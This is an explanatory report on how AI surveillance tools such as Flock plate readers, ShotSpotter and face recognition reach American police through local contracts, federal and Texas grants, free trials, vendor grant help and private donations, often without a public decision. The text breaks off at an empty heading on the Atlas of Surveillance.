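# Local procurement and the spread of AI surveillance: the evidence on how it happens and what constrains it

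## What local agencies buy, and who decides

AI surveillance is the use of machine recognition to identify, track or flag people, vehicles or sounds. Much of it came to the United States through procurement, the process by which a government buys goods or services from an outside supplier, as one police department, city or county after another signed a contract with a company. Congress never voted to create a national network of cameras that read license plates, yet an officer in one state can now look up where a car has been in another. Local buying may be the main way this technology spreads, and rules on local buying may therefore be the place to restrain it. Testing either idea requires knowing what the systems do and how a city comes to own or, more often, rent one.

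### The systems

An automated license plate reader, or ALPR, is a camera that photographs passing vehicles, reads their plates and stores the time and place in a searchable database. Police mount the cameras on poles, streetlights, overpasses and patrol cars, according to *Automated License Plate Readers*, a guide from the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group. *Federal Legislation and Oversight of Law Enforcement Use of Automated License Plate* (2026), a Congressional Research Service briefing for members of Congress, explains that an algorithm finds the plate in the image, converts the characters to text and compares the text with "hot lists" of wanted vehicles. If there is a match, an officer gets an alert. Plates that match nothing can also go into the database, which lets police trace a car's past movements.

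Computers have long been able to read the characters on a license plate, and newer AI also recognizes the vehicle. One of the largest networks of plate readers belongs to Flock Safety, an Atlanta company that has contracts with more than 5,000 law enforcement agencies, according to Michigan Public's *Why some cities are ditching their Flock license plate readers* (2026). A Flock Safety brochure included in a local government's meeting papers describes cloud software that reads the plate, identifies the vehicle's color and make, and keeps the result searchable for up to 30 days. *Vehicle Recognition Software for Investigation-grade LPR* (Lieberman, 2026), a post on the company's blog, also lists decals, racks, toolboxes and missing plates among the features the software recognizes. An officer without a plate number can therefore search for, say, a blue pickup with a toolbox.

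Flock is the vendor, the company that sells or leases the system and usually hosts its data. It also runs a sharing network that lets one agency search data that others have collected. Sharing creates spillover, meaning that a council's decision to put up cameras affects drivers from other towns, who had no vote on it.

Face recognition software finds a face in an image, converts its features into a mathematical template, and compares that template with those of known faces to produce a similarity score. Unlocking a phone takes a one-to-one comparison, but investigators more often use one-to-many search, which checks a face against a whole database, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Facial Recognition Technology* (2026). Each step can go wrong. A 2025 study for the Department of Homeland Security, cited in the same report, tested some current systems that rely on older, nonproprietary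 methods. In certain realistic scenarios, these systems detected the faces of 99.7% of lighter-skinned people but only about 76% of darker-skinned people, so the software failed many darker-skinned people before it could compare their faces with any others.

Gunshot detection uses outdoor acoustic sensors to tell police where someone has fired a gun. The best-known brand is SoundThinking's ShotSpotter. Its software flags possible gunfire, and an employee reviews the sound before police receive an alert, according to the staff report in the City of Sacramento's *Agreement* (2025). A competing product that the city considered relied on AI alone for this review.

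Drones are not always AI surveillance. *Law Enforcement and Technology* (Congressional Research Service, 2023) describes police using them to gather intelligence and evidence, among other uses. A drone that sends video to its pilot involves no machine recognition of people or vehicles unless software also picks out faces or license plates in the video. The FBI has asked companies about drones that would recognize both in real time, according to Biometric Update's *Law Enforcement* news page, though that is a federal request and not a local purchase.

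A real-time crime center is a room with staff and software that bring together feeds from street cameras, license plate readers, body cameras, drones, gunshot detectors and 911 dispatch. New York City's police opened the first in 2005, according to Police1, a news site for officers. Police1 also cites a trade association's count of more than 300 departments that now have one. The AI is in the video analytics that departments are adding, which use deep learning to find things in footage that nobody has time to watch. Even without these analytics, combining the feeds can let a department follow events as they happen, which Police1 calls "video as live operational awareness", instead of using video only as evidence afterward.

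### Chiefs, sheriffs and councils

American policing has many buyers. The Bureau of Justice Statistics' *Census of State and Local Law Enforcement Agencies, 2018* (2022) counted 17,541 state and local agencies, of which 67% were local police departments and 17% were sheriffs' offices. State and local governments spent $151.6 billion on police in 2023, according to the Council on Criminal Justice's *Policing* (2021, updated 2026). A surveillance contract worth $500,000 a year is small relative to that total, and a local council can easily overlook it.

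A police chief usually serves at the pleasure of a mayor or other city executive, as Law Officer's *Sheriff vs Chief* explains. In many cities that executive is a professional city manager hired by the council. Elected chiefs are rare. The Coast News found only one California city, Santa Clara, that has its own police department and elects its chief. The council passes the budget and votes on larger contracts. A purchasing office runs the bidding and checks that the paperwork meets city rules.

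Almost every county has a sheriff with countywide authority, according to *The Rural Texas Sheriff*, and voters elect sheriffs in 46 states. The National Sheriffs' Association's *Preserve the Office of Sheriff*, which argues for keeping sheriffs elected, stresses that the county board does not directly control them. The board can generally still refuse to fund plate readers, but unlike a police chief, a sheriff who wants them has no boss to persuade.

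Power over a system can also be split between the people who run it and the people who pay for it. In Flagstaff, Arizona, the police department cut the time it kept plate data from 30 days to 14 and withdrew from Flock's statewide and national lookups. The council decided whether to have the cameras at all, and it voted to end the contract. In Chicago, Mayor Brandon Johnson and the council fought over who controlled ShotSpotter, and Johnson vetoed the council's attempt to take control (South Side Weekly, *Johnson Vetoes Council Attempt to Wrest Control of ShotSpotter*).

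### One purchase from start to finish

Sacramento's 2025 contract for gunshot detection is a fairly ordinary purchase, although it skipped one of the usual steps.

In 2025 the police asked to continue using ShotSpotter, which they had first tried in north Sacramento in 2015 as a one-year pilot. The council had approved expansions to two more areas in 2016 and 2017. Staff argued that most gunfire never produces a 911 call, because only 607 of the 4,136 ShotSpotter alerts from 2020 to 2024 came with a call from the public. The staff report lists the other 3,529 alerts among the technology's achievements, but the count alone doesn't show how many were unreported gunfire and how many could have been other noises.

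Next, the purchasing office normally publishes what the city wants, companies submit competing bids or proposals, and staff compare them and recommend one. Purchases below a cost threshold may be exempt from competitive bidding or from a council vote. A city can also buy under a contract that another government or a purchasing body has already negotiated, which is called cooperative purchasing or piggybacking. Sacramento's staff instead asked the council to suspend bidding by a two-thirds vote. They said that only one competitor sold a similar system and that switching would mean about three months of less reliable detection. The argument about switching favors whichever company already has the contract, and staff could make it again when this contract ends in 2030.

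The contract is SoundThinking's standard document. It gives the city a license to use the service and its data for internal purposes, but no ownership of either. It also defines terms for plate readers, weapons detection and crime forecasting software, although the request to the council covered only gunshot detection. Presumably this makes those products easier to add later. The price could not exceed $2,654,445 over five years. Staff had identified $314,600 of city money and $491,879 from a federal grant program, enough to cover costs through September 2027.

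Sacramento's code requires the city to post any agreement above $1 million for at least ten days before the council acts, unless two-thirds of the council waives the rule. Governing reported that officials put the contract on the consent calendar that summer, a list of supposedly uncontroversial items, then pulled it before the vote. In September the council debated it for more than an hour and approved it 8 to 1. Members also asked the police for an annual review, according to CBS News' *Sacramento approves $2 million ShotSpotter deal despite concerns over effectiveness, cost*. The old contract had expired in June, but the sensors had stayed on. The new agreement has an effective date of June 15, about twelve weeks before the council voted on it.

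On paper, a contract like this ends unless the city renews it. SoundThinking sends a renewal notice with new prices about 90 days before the term runs out, and a city that lets the contract lapse, which is called nonrenewal, loses access. Sacramento can also terminate without cause at any time, according to Government Technology's *Sacramento, Calif., Extends Use of Gunshot Detection Tech*. But the summer of 2025 suggests that an expiry date means little if nobody turns the system off. In 2026 Detroit's council voted 5 to 4 to extend its contract by just nine months, for $2 million, as BridgeDetroit's *ShotSpotter contract extension approved* reported. Even a city that ends a contract may buy the same capability from another company, which is called vendor substitution and leaves the surveillance in place.

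### What might restrain a purchase

An oversight ordinance is a local law that requires public notice, a written use policy and usually a council vote before an agency acquires surveillance technology. The use policy states what police may use the system for, who may search it, how long the agency keeps the data and who it shares the data with. Many ordinances follow the American Civil Liberties Union's model, Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS). According to the ACLU of Massachusetts' *Community Control Over Police Surveillance (CCOPS)*, the model is meant to make police get "community buy-in" before they acquire anything new. Some cities also require yearly reports, such as the San Francisco Police Department's *Shotspotter Audio Recorder Annual Surveillance Report 2024* (2024), which covers costs, staffing and requests for public records.

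Audits usually come after the purchase. Auditors may test whether a system works, or review its search logs to see what officers looked for and why. An audit probably has the most influence when a council ties it to a renewal date. In Minneapolis, for example, a council committee approved an audit and independent review of ShotSpotter to inform the decision on whether to extend it beyond 2026, Sahan Journal reported.

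Purchasing rules govern how a government spends money, whatever it is buying. Sacramento's ten-day posting requirement applies to large agreements generally, whether for office furniture or microphones. Because the requirement depends on price, a free trial may not trigger it, however much the system records.

### The claim in three parts

The idea that local procurement drives the spread of AI surveillance contains three statements, and any of them could be true without the others:

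1. Most of the growth comes through local purchases.
2. No national body decided on it.
3. Vendors, more than local demand, set its pace.

The growth is local if contracts and invoices trace most new cameras and sensors to agreements that cities, counties and sheriffs signed, rather than to states, federal agencies or private owners. The answer is likely to be mixed. The Congressional Research Service notes that private entities also use plate readers, and GAO, the audit office of Congress, has examined how Customs and Border Protection, Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) and the Secret Service use surveillance technology in public spaces. The answer may also differ by technology. ICE has reportedly been running one-to-many face searches from a phone app, which didn't require any city council to buy anything. The answer also depends on what is counted, since local agencies probably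 account for a larger share of cameras than of searches.

The Congressional Research Service reported in September 2026 that no specific federal framework governs police use of plate readers, although general laws on investigations and a patchwork of state rules apply. This gives some support to the claim that surveillance technology spreads without a national decision, but federal funding complicates it. About three fifths of the money Sacramento had lined up for ShotSpotter came from a Justice Department grant program. Such a grant is not a federal decision that the system should exist, but it can influence whether a city adopts one. The claim would be weaker if grant rules favored a particular technology, or if adoption jumped whenever a grant program opened. Similar growth in places that paid out of their own budgets would support it.

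It is much harder to tell whether vendors or local demand drive adoption, because marketing works partly by creating demand. The useful evidence is the order of events. A department that looks for a supplier to solve an existing problem is evidence of local demand, while one that accepts a trial and later finds a use for the product is evidence of vendor influence. Norfolk, Virginia, seems to be a case of local demand. Its police were at one point short of about a third of their usual staff and sought help from technology, starting with 172 Flock cameras, according to StateTech's *How Real-Time Crime Centers Help Police Respond Faster and Solve More Cases* (2026). However, StateTech is a trade magazine, and a vendor's marketing could describe the purchase the same way.

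Hendrix and colleagues published a national survey in 2017 that compared the strategies police agencies said they followed with their use of six technologies. According to a summary by the Illinois Criminal Justice Information Authority, a state agency, the survey found few significant links. Plate readers were one exception, since their use was associated with predictive policing. Overall, the results pointed toward "entropic" adoption, or haphazard buying without a clear purpose. This weakens the idea that departments buy technology to carry out a plan. It doesn't show that vendors drove the purchases instead, since agencies may have copied their neighbors or spent a grant because it was available.

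Chicago's debate over ShotSpotter involved both lobbying and appeals to public support. South Side Weekly reported that a lobbyist who sat with a SoundThinking vice president had helped one alderman write an ordinance that passed that May. Another alderman said that 72% of residents polled in the ward wanted to keep ShotSpotter or something like it.

Company accounts give limited evidence on whether vendors or buyers drive adoption. SoundThinking sold hard in 2025, spending 56 cents on sales and marketing for every dollar of new annual contract value, and ShotSpotter went live in 10 new cities. But SoundThinking's third-quarter revenue fell 4% from the year before when a few American customers were slow with their contracts, so buyers can at least slow adoption. A better test would compare similar cities that a vendor did and did not approach, and see how many in the second group bought a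 system anyway.

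## Purchase records: how systems arrive without a public decision

Contracts, grant applications and council minutes can show who proposed a surveillance system, who paid for it and when elected officials found out. In Seattle, council member Nick Licata recalled arriving at a committee meeting and seeing drones on the table. "We didn't even know we owned drones," he said, and someone answered that the council had approved them two years earlier.

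Catherine Crump's *Surveillance Policy Making by Procurement* (2016) opened with Licata's story and reconstructed purchases in three West Coast cities. Crump, a Berkeley law professor who had worked for the ACLU, argued that federal grants let police acquire surveillance equipment before anyone answerable to local voters understood it. Since nobody had written a policy, the purchase set it in practice.

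### Seattle, Oakland and San Diego

Seattle's police bought their drone in 2010 for about $82,500, with money from a 2008 Department of Homeland Security grant. The council had authorized the police chief to accept about $3.6 million to train first responders for terrorist attacks, and the ordinance didn't mention a drone. Council members learned of the drone from the news in 2012, after the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF) sued the Federal Aviation Administration for its drone records and the agency released a list of authorized users that included Seattle's police.

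The police then tried to win people over by holding an open house, where residents shouted insults, and by asking for comments on a draft use policy. Some residents replied that the department could rewrite its own policy whenever it liked. The mayor ended the program in February 2013, a day after a hostile public hearing. Seattle gave the drone to Los Angeles, where protests kept it on the ground as well.

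Seattle's council did vote on the city's other controversial purchase of those years, but based on misleading information. In May 2012 it unanimously accepted nearly $5 million in federal port security money for a wireless "mesh" network that would keep emergency communications working if cell service failed and carry video from thirty cameras. Police officials told the council that the cameras would watch port facilities and the shoreline, but they also put cameras in parts of downtown where many people lived and there were no port facilities. Reporters later discovered that the network could track any device with wi-fi. The mayor had already asked the police not to turn it on, and the next mayor said in 2014 that the city might never do so. By then the council had passed the country's first ordinance requiring its approval before a city department acquires surveillance equipment.

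Oakland's staff were much more open, but this made little difference at first. In 2009 they told the council that they and the Port of Oakland were applying for a grant to build a Domain Awareness Center, which would combine feeds from existing cameras and sensors and "ultimately establish a citywide system". Crump concluded that the idea probably came from federal grant administrators, who favored regional projects, rather than from the city. In July 2010 staff asked the council's public safety committee for permission to accept $2.9 million. No member asked a question, no resident spoke, and the committee approved the request in under two minutes. At the full council it was one of 65 items on the consent calendar, which members pass with a single vote, and again nobody commented.

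Three years later staff returned for up to $2 million more. Council member Dan Kalb asked whether the cameras were all on port property. The city's emergency manager said the center would also integrate any existing city cameras, and the committee approved the money anyway. But residents had noticed the exchange. About a dozen spoke against the center at the next council meeting, fifty came two weeks later, and 149 signed up to speak in March 2014. Edward Snowden's disclosures about the National Security Agency, which began weeks before the 2013 vote, probably contributed to the opposition. So did the fact that the center now had forty city traffic cameras, when staff had spoken of four or five the previous summer. A closely divided council confined the center to the port and asked a group of residents to draft a privacy policy, which the council passed unanimously in 2015.

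San Diego's purchase was face recognition. Seattle's drone and camera network were not AI surveillance, as far as Crump's account shows, and Oakland's center mostly combined ordinary video with gunshot detection. In 2007 the Justice Department gave $418,000 to ARJIS, an agency that shares data among 82 law enforcement bodies in the San Diego region. ARJIS built a system that let an officer photograph someone with a tablet, compared the picture with local booking photos, and returned up to ten possible matches within about fifteen seconds. Officers seem to have started using it in 2011, without a written use policy. When EFF and the Center for Investigative Reporting made it public in 2013, officers from 25 agencies were using it, and 178 tablets had the software.

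Almost nobody was in a position to object. ARJIS belonged to SANDAG, a regional planning association that mainly dealt with transportation and housing and whose meetings the public did not attend. Local elected officials made up SANDAG's board, but on the committee that supervised ARJIS, law enforcement held nine votes and elected officials held six. A subcommittee of chiefs and sheriffs held most of the real power. One board member said it would have taken "years of research" to find out what the agency was spending money on.

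After the exposure, the board adopted a use policy under which ARJIS deletes the photos officers take within 24 hours, and it began requiring board approval for federal grant applications. It rejected a proposal to give elected officials a 6–5 majority on the committee. The police chiefs wanted "an equal voice", and the board gave each side six votes. By February 2015 the system had about 800 registered users.

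Crump picked these cities because enough information about them was available, which was the case only because a news outlet or a nonprofit had exposed each purchase. Crump acknowledged that cases chosen this way can't support causal conclusions. They also can't show how common such purchases are, because a department that explains what it wants, answers the council's questions and wins a vote is unlikely to appear in a law review. Reporters and advocacy groups also uncovered most of the recent cases below, so these cases show that systems can arrive without a public decision and how that happens, but not what share of systems arrive that way.

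### Who answers for a grant

Police who want cameras normally have to ask the council for local money, and the council must weigh the cameras against other uses for it. A federal grant removes most of this choice, because Congress and a federal agency have already decided what the money is for. The police apply, and the council votes on whether to accept. Turning the grant down saves local taxpayers nothing. Libby Schaaf, then an Oakland council member, made this argument before the 2013 vote, warning that without approval "we jeopardize losing valuable resources".

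The people who designed the grant aren't accountable to Oakland's voters. None of the statutes or regulations behind the grants in Crump's three cases required local elected officials to take part in choosing the technology. The federal agencies also didn't require anyone to decide how long to keep the data or who could see it. Local officials could have insisted on such rules when the technology was purchased, but they didn't.

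Crump saw a constitutional problem with these federal grants. The Supreme Court forbids Congress to order state and local officials to run federal programs, but it allows Congress to offer them money with conditions, partly because voters should then know whom to blame. In Seattle and Oakland, residents blamed their councils and largely ignored the federal government. Other legal scholars see no confusion in this. Brian Galle, whom Crump cites, argued that a grant is a bargain like any other and that local officials who accept a bad one deserve the blame. This seems right for Oakland, where staff had told the council what they were building. It fits San Diego less well, since few residents knew the responsible body existed.

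The sums were large. Crump compiled totals for the main programs in the years after the attacks of September 11, 2001:

| Program | Purpose | Period | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| State Homeland Security Program | Terrorism and other threats, through the states | 2003–2014 | $9.9 billion |
| Urban Areas Security Initiative | The same, for high-risk cities | 2003–2014 | $8.4 billion |
| Justice Assistance Grants | General criminal justice | 2003–2014 | Nearly $3.8 billion |
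| Port Security Grant Program | Ports | From 2002 | Nearly $2.9 billion |
| Operation Stonegarden | Border security | 2008–2014 | $361 million |

Surveillance accounted for an unknown share of this, since the programs also paid for training and other equipment and few tracked spending by category. The Justice Assistance Grants were an exception. In the 2012 program year, 113 state and local governments used them to buy license plate readers and 371 to buy video observation equipment. Those numbers are modest in a country with more than 17,000 police agencies, but they cover only one year of one program.

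Money meant for counterterrorism often ended up supporting everyday policing. In 2013 the council in Tacoma, Washington, accepted about $190,000 in port security money for a device that was supposed to help against improvised bombs. Police records later showed 168 uses of the device, a cell phone tracker, in cases ranging from murder to the theft of a city laptop, none involving a bomb. License plate readers followed a similar pattern. Maryland's intelligence-sharing center collected about 35 million plate reads in the first five months of 2012. Only 59 were of cars registered to people on a gang or terrorism watch list, while about 90,000 involved suspended or revoked licenses or missed emissions checks.

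Federal agencies could write rules on AI into their grants. Bateyko and Levy (2025), in *One Bad NOFO?*, checked how often they do so in notices of funding opportunity (NOFOs), which tell applicants what a grant is for and what conditions apply. They searched 40,514 notices from 2009 to 2024 for terms such as "artificial intelligence" and "machine learning", and read the 633 that matched. Of these, 407 funded AI or encouraged applicants to use it, and only nine set criteria or conditions specific to AI. One of the nine, a 2018 Justice Department program for tools against human trafficking, required grantees to hand over their prototypes for outside auditing. Several others were unrelated to policing, such as a Library of Congress program that barred generative AI from teaching materials.

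The search probably missed many surveillance grants. Agencies often post the full notices on their own websites, which the search didn't cover, and a notice offering money for "license plate readers" would have matched only if it also contained one of the AI terms. So the result is better evidence of how federal agencies treat AI in general than of how they treat police cameras.

Bateyko and Levy also describe what can happen when a grant doesn't restrict surveillance. Public housing authorities bought security cameras with crime-prevention money from the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD). Some then used face recognition to track tenants, or searched the video for lease violations that could justify an eviction. When members of Congress complained, HUD answered that the housing authorities had broken no rules. It later banned automated surveillance in future grants, so it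 evidently was able to set such a condition.

### A dollar on Texas car insurance

State funding can also separate whoever pays for a surveillance system from whoever votes on it. In 2023 the Texas Legislature unanimously added $1 a year to the fee on car insurance policies to fight catalytic converter theft. The Texas Tribune (2026) found that the Motor Vehicle Crime Prevention Authority, a small state agency whose board members are mostly the governor's appointees, had since spent at least $30 million of the proceeds on at least 3,200 Flock cameras. Local agencies got about 2,000 of these through 95 grants, and the state police got $15.9 million for almost 1,200 others.

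The authority doesn't itemize what it spends on Flock. The Tribune's reporters worked out the total from the authority's meeting records and from documents of 101 city councils and county commissions that had approved or discussed the grants. They found no clear record of what another 124 grants had bought, so the true figure is probably higher. The total is stronger evidence than a single exposé because the reporters examined a whole program, whether or not anyone in a given town had complained.

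The bill did not mention plate readers. Its author, Senator Carol Alvarado, said of the cameras, "I did not have that in mind when we passed the bill". The authority had asked law enforcement how best to spend the money, and plate readers easily beat overtime for investigators and extra training. So police wanted the cameras, whatever had shaped their view. (After the Tribune's inquiries, Governor Greg Abbott halted state funding for Flock cameras.)

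Many local councils voted on the grants, but the legislature never considered whether to pay for a camera network. The cameras cost the councils' own budgets little or nothing. Grants covered the entire Flock networks of Laredo and El Paso, with 165 and 150 cameras. Cibolo, a city of 36,000 people near San Antonio, went from 11 cameras to 52. A police lieutenant there told the authority's board that neighboring departments had been looking at the cameras "specifically through" its grants, "so we started looking as well". In Temple, a police analyst said the city would have nowhere near as many cameras without the state's money. Grant recipients have good reason to praise a grant, but in Cibolo, at least, the police seem to have become interested in the cameras after grants became available.

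"Local procurement" is therefore a loose description. Volunteers with the anti-surveillance project DeFlock have mapped about 13,000 Flock cameras in Texas, and by that count the insurance fee has paid for roughly one in four. In most of those cases a city or county chose the cameras and signed for them, but a state board supplied the money, and its chair, Laredo police chief Miguel Rodriguez, said in 2023 that he hoped to "cover the entire state".

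### Free trials, grant help and ready-made rules

A free trial can bring in a system before anyone has to fund it. In December 2025, San Diego's police signed up for a one-year pilot of Flock Nova, software that lets officers search plate reads, video, 911 calls and police records in one place. Axios' *Scoop* (2026) revealed, after a public records request, that the first year was free and each later year would cost $230,000.

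San Diego has an oversight ordinance and a privacy board, but the board hadn't heard of the Nova contract until Axios shared it. The police said the ordinance exempts software that only analyzes data from technology the city has already approved. The board doesn't decide what is exempt. "If something is exempt it never gets to us," its chair said. The police also said that Nova was meant to save officers from logging in to several systems, that it wouldn't have included plate reader data, and that they had never activated it and no longer planned to. Nobody seems to have been searched with Nova, but the department could have started using it without telling the public.

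Vendors sometimes keep providing a system after police stop paying for it. EFF, which campaigns against these arrangements, reports that police in Fall River, Massachusetts, decided not to pay ShotSpotter's $90,000 annual fee, partly because of frequent false alarms, but kept using the system when the company offered it for free. Denver's police have been trying out drones from two competing suppliers. In many places, a trial doesn't have to go before anyone outside the police department, although it is a sensible way to test whether a product works, and a council might well prefer one to a five-year contract.

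Other vendors help police find outside funding. Flock Safety and Lexipol, which sells policies and other services to police departments, offer free help with grants for plate readers. Police1's *Get Help With Grant Funding for Flock* lists research, alerts about new grants and feedback on applications, with no guarantee of success. Flock has also advertised a webinar with a Lexipol grant specialist about a $50 million funding opportunity for police in New York State, held about two weeks before the deadline. Flock's *How Law Enforcement Agencies Are Funding Modern Technology Without Breaking the Budget* recommends the Texas vehicle crime authority, among other funders.

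California's grants against retail theft, worth more than $242 million from 2023 to 2027, give some idea of how police and vendors respond to such funding. The Appeal's *Cops Used the Shoplifting Panic to Buy Tons of New Equipment* reviewed the applications and reported that roughly 70% of police agencies, presumably of those that applied, had requested plate readers from Flock or Motorola. Flock had spent more than $280,000 on lobbying in California, including lobbying the board that oversaw the grants. Another company, 3SI, offered to help departments fill out their requests if they bought its GPS trackers. The Appeal is openly critical of the police, but the 70% figure comes from the departments' own applications. The applications don't show how many agencies would have requested plate readers without any lobbying.

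A grant may also cover only a system's initial cost. EFF reports that a $50,000 grant in Sumner, Washington, paid for the first year of a Flock system, after which the city owed about $39,000 a year. By the time the council has to fund the system itself, the cameras are installed and detectives are used to them.

Even the rules can come from outside the department. Vallejo Police Department's *Automated License Plate Readers (ALPRs)* (2021), the California city's use policy, carries a Lexipol copyright notice and the line "Published with permission by Vallejo Police Department". The meeting papers on a Flock program in Kensington, another Bay Area community, include a copy. Small departments rarely have a lawyer who knows this field, and a professionally written policy is probably better than none, which was the starting point in Crump's three cities. A copyright notice also doesn't show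 how much a department changed the text. But if an ordinance requires a written policy, a department can comply by adopting a standard text, without any local discussion of how long to keep data or whom to share them with. Lexipol also has a business reason to help the program go ahead, because it works with Flock on the grants.

### Private money

Las Vegas has one of the larger donor-funded police camera networks. Its Metropolitan Police Department has about 200 Flock cameras on city and county property, according to The Nevada Independent's *Vegas police are big users of license plate readers*. Most of the money has come from the family foundation of venture capitalist Ben Horowitz and Felicia Horowitz. In October 2025, the foundation gave almost $1.9 million for plate readers and $2.47 million for software, including Nova.

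The gifts go to a nonprofit police foundation, which Nevada's open meeting law doesn't cover. The Clark County Commission's 2025 minutes show no discussion of the cameras. The police department's fiscal affairs committee did record the amounts in its minutes, so the purchase wasn't secret, but residents had few chances to say whether they wanted it. The foundation has also had a say in who can use the network. It signed a memorandum indicating that the local school district had been able to use it since August 2024, as The Nevada Independent's *Clark County School District has tapped into Flock license plate reader cameras* reported. The district then paused its use.

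Horowitz's firm, Andreessen Horowitz, invests in the companies that made the donated drones and plate readers, according to the Las Vegas Review-Journal. Andrew Ferguson, a law professor who studies police technology, told the Independent that the donors have a financial interest in showing that Flock works in Las Vegas, because the company can then sell to other cities. Felicia Horowitz has given a different reason for the donations, saying that crime and weak policing have hurt Black communities, including the ones she grew up in. Both could be true, and the donors' motives don't change how the donations affect public consent.

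Donated technology can still go through public review. In Los Angeles, the civilian Police Commission must approve donations to the police department, and those above about $18,000 also had to go to the city council under the rules described in the Los Angeles Times' *Flaws in LAPD's process for accepting outside donations cited; fixes promised* (2020). The same article reported that the police had accepted nearly $350,000 in technology, equipment and travel money from the Los Angeles Police Foundation without the proper approvals, so the rule was easy to miss or ignore. Review does create a public record, however. LAist's *LAPD approves $2.1 million expansion of drone first responder program* reported that when the foundation paid for more Skydio drones in 2026, a police official had to answer questions about who controls the footage. In Atlanta, public access took a lawsuit, in which a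 Georgia court ruled that the city's police foundation must follow public records law for some of what it does and buys on behalf of the police, according to EFF.

### The case that police and vendors make

Police and vendors say that the technology solves crimes and that the ordinary budget has no room for it. They rarely describe any of this as a way to avoid a public decision. Rodriguez called catalytic converter theft a "mobile, high-volume, low-witness crime" in which the vehicle is often the only lead. A sergeant in Pasadena, Texas, told the state authority that Flock cameras produced more leads than six extra investigators could handle. The authority credits plate readers with about 1,660 cleared converter theft cases in 2025, from 62,000 searches, although it's hard to know how many police would have solved anyway. A Flock spokesperson told the Tribune that sharing data had helped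 find more than 10,000 missing people in a year.

Donors make a similar argument about budgets. According to a file the LAPD (2026) sent to its commissioners, the Los Angeles Police Foundation pays for equipment and programs "that would otherwise be unfunded". Flock Safety's *How to Fund a License Plate Reader (LPR) Program in 2026* is written for departments that have concluded they can't afford the cameras. It suggests using money seized from suspects, profits from jail commissaries and taxes on alcohol and gambling, most of which police "already have access to". The company also supplies a ready-to-send letter asking local businesses to take part. Flock says many agencies combine two or three sources to start a program "before moving costs into the general fund". It presents this as a selling point, while EFF objects to much the same sequence.

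Police departments also need less persuading to buy surveillance technology when neighboring agencies already use it. When police in Troy, Michigan, asked their council for Flock cameras, the City of Troy memo listed seven nearby agencies that already used plate readers. It added that the readers in Troy's own patrol cars had helped find seven stolen vehicles.

A shortage of money is enough to explain most of these purchases. In a few cases, officials clearly knew that elected representatives or residents opposed the equipment and looked for another way to install it. Seattle's council had barred the use of certain funds for cameras in parks, and in 2008 the police used other funds to install three cameras without telling the council. In April 2026 Rodriguez suggested that where local governments didn't want Flock, the Texas state police could put cameras on state land beside the roads. "And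 there's nothing that they can tell us," he said. He later told the Tribune that the state network gives police a tool they need in places hostile to the cameras.

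## Surveys and counts: how far the technology has spread, and through whom

Scholars and reporters have mostly studied police surveillance in big cities, but most American police departments are small. The median local department had eight full-time officers in 2008, and in 2016 more than two-thirds of departments served fewer than 10,000 people. Legal scholars are unlikely to write about what one small town buys, but a national survey can at least show which systems it has.

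### What departments said they had

*Surveying Surveillance* (Oliver and Kugler, 2022) reports on a survey that included these towns. CivicPulse, which polls local officials, ran it online in June and July 2020. It invited 7,339 heads of police departments, drawn at random from local governments with more than 1,000 residents, and promised them anonymity. Of those invited, 434 (5.9%) answered.

| Share of departments using | All | Under 2,600 residents | 2,600–10,000 | Over 10,000 |
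|---|---|---|---|---|
| License plate readers | 23.8% | 7.4% | 15.8% | 36.0% |
| Face recognition | 9.7% | 7.4% | 9.6% | 10.6% |
| Drones | 26.8% | 4.4% | 13.9% | 45.0% |
| Video cameras on public ways | 32.3% | 20.6% | 30.9% | 37.5% |
| Body cameras | 61.0% | 70.6% | 53.9% | 63.5% |

Only the first two rows cover AI surveillance, although software can analyze the video that the other devices record. The overall figures also overrepresent larger places. Nearly half of the departments that answered served more than 10,000 people, compared with less than a third of departments nationally. Correcting for this would lower the share with plate readers from 24% to roughly 20%.

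With such a low response rate, the departments that answered may differ from those that didn't. The survey also took place weeks after the murder of George Floyd, when police facing protests may have been reluctant to discuss surveillance. The wording of the questions also affected the answers. In a list of technologies, 32% of departments ticked video cameras on public ways, but 44% said they put cameras in public spaces when a later question began with the statement that police often do so.

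Face recognition is especially hard to measure by surveying police chiefs, because they don't always know their officers are using it. Oliver and Kugler cite a BuzzFeed News investigation that found officers using Clearview AI's software without their superiors' approval or knowledge. No department in the survey reported live face recognition, which scans the people passing a camera.

Oliver and Kugler also asked departments why they had gone without certain technologies. In 2020, lack of money held back far more departments than opposition or law did. Of those without face recognition, 56% said it was too expensive and 50% had never seriously considered it. For surveillance cameras, the figures were 68% and 29%. In both cases, only about a fifth mentioned privacy, and a similar share or fewer mentioned a lack of political support. No respondent reported a legal ban on using plate readers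 or face recognition. Some states and cities restricted them at the time, but such rules were too rare to appear in a sample of this size.

Of the roughly 40 departments that used face recognition, 16% had their own policy on it, 58% had none, and the rest were writing one or didn't know.

### Federal statistics

The Bureau of Justice Statistics periodically surveys a nationally representative sample of police agencies. Brooks (2023), in *Sheriffs’ Offices, Procedures, Policies, and Technology, 2020*, published the bureau's figures on the technologies that sheriffs' offices regularly used:

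| Full-time-equivalent deputies | License plate readers | Face recognition | Gunshot detection |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 or more | 89.7% | 31.0%* | 24.1%* |
| 250–499 | 78.3% | 28.3% | 11.7%* |
| 100–249 | 60.9% | 8.1% | 5.4%* |
| 50–99 | 34.5% | 2.8%* | 5.9%* |
| 25–49 | 25.4% | 1.5%* | 2.8%* |
| 24 or fewer | 3.7%* | 2.6%* | 3.0%* |
| All offices | 20.1% | 3.9% | 4.0% |
| Share of all deputies who work in such an office | 60.7% | 22.2% | 11.9% |

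*The bureau advises caution, because the estimate comes from ten or fewer cases or varies widely.

Only one in five sheriffs' offices used plate readers, but those offices employed three-fifths of all deputies, so the technology can look rare or widespread depending on which figure is cited. The share of deputies is probably closer to what residents experience, since large offices tend to serve large populations. Every city police department serving more than a million people used plate readers in 2020, according to a 2024 Congressional Research Service report.

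Large agencies had bought license plate readers well before then. *The rapid diffusion of license plate readers in US law enforcement agencies* (Lum, Koper, Willis and colleagues, 2019) surveyed agencies with at least 100 officers and found that two-thirds or more used the readers, over three times as many as a decade earlier. They typically had only about eight each.

Smaller agencies seem to have followed mostly after 2020. In a national survey with data from 2014, 20% of agencies had plate readers, about the same share as the 2020 surveys suggest. In Virginia, 51% of the 275 agencies that reported to the state's Department of Criminal Justice Services for 2024 had them. Virginia may not be typical, and the surveys covered different kinds of agencies, but the difference between a fifth and a half is too large to dismiss. The Bureau of Justice Statistics ran its next national survey throughout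 2025, and its figures should eventually settle the question.

### The Atlas of Surveillance

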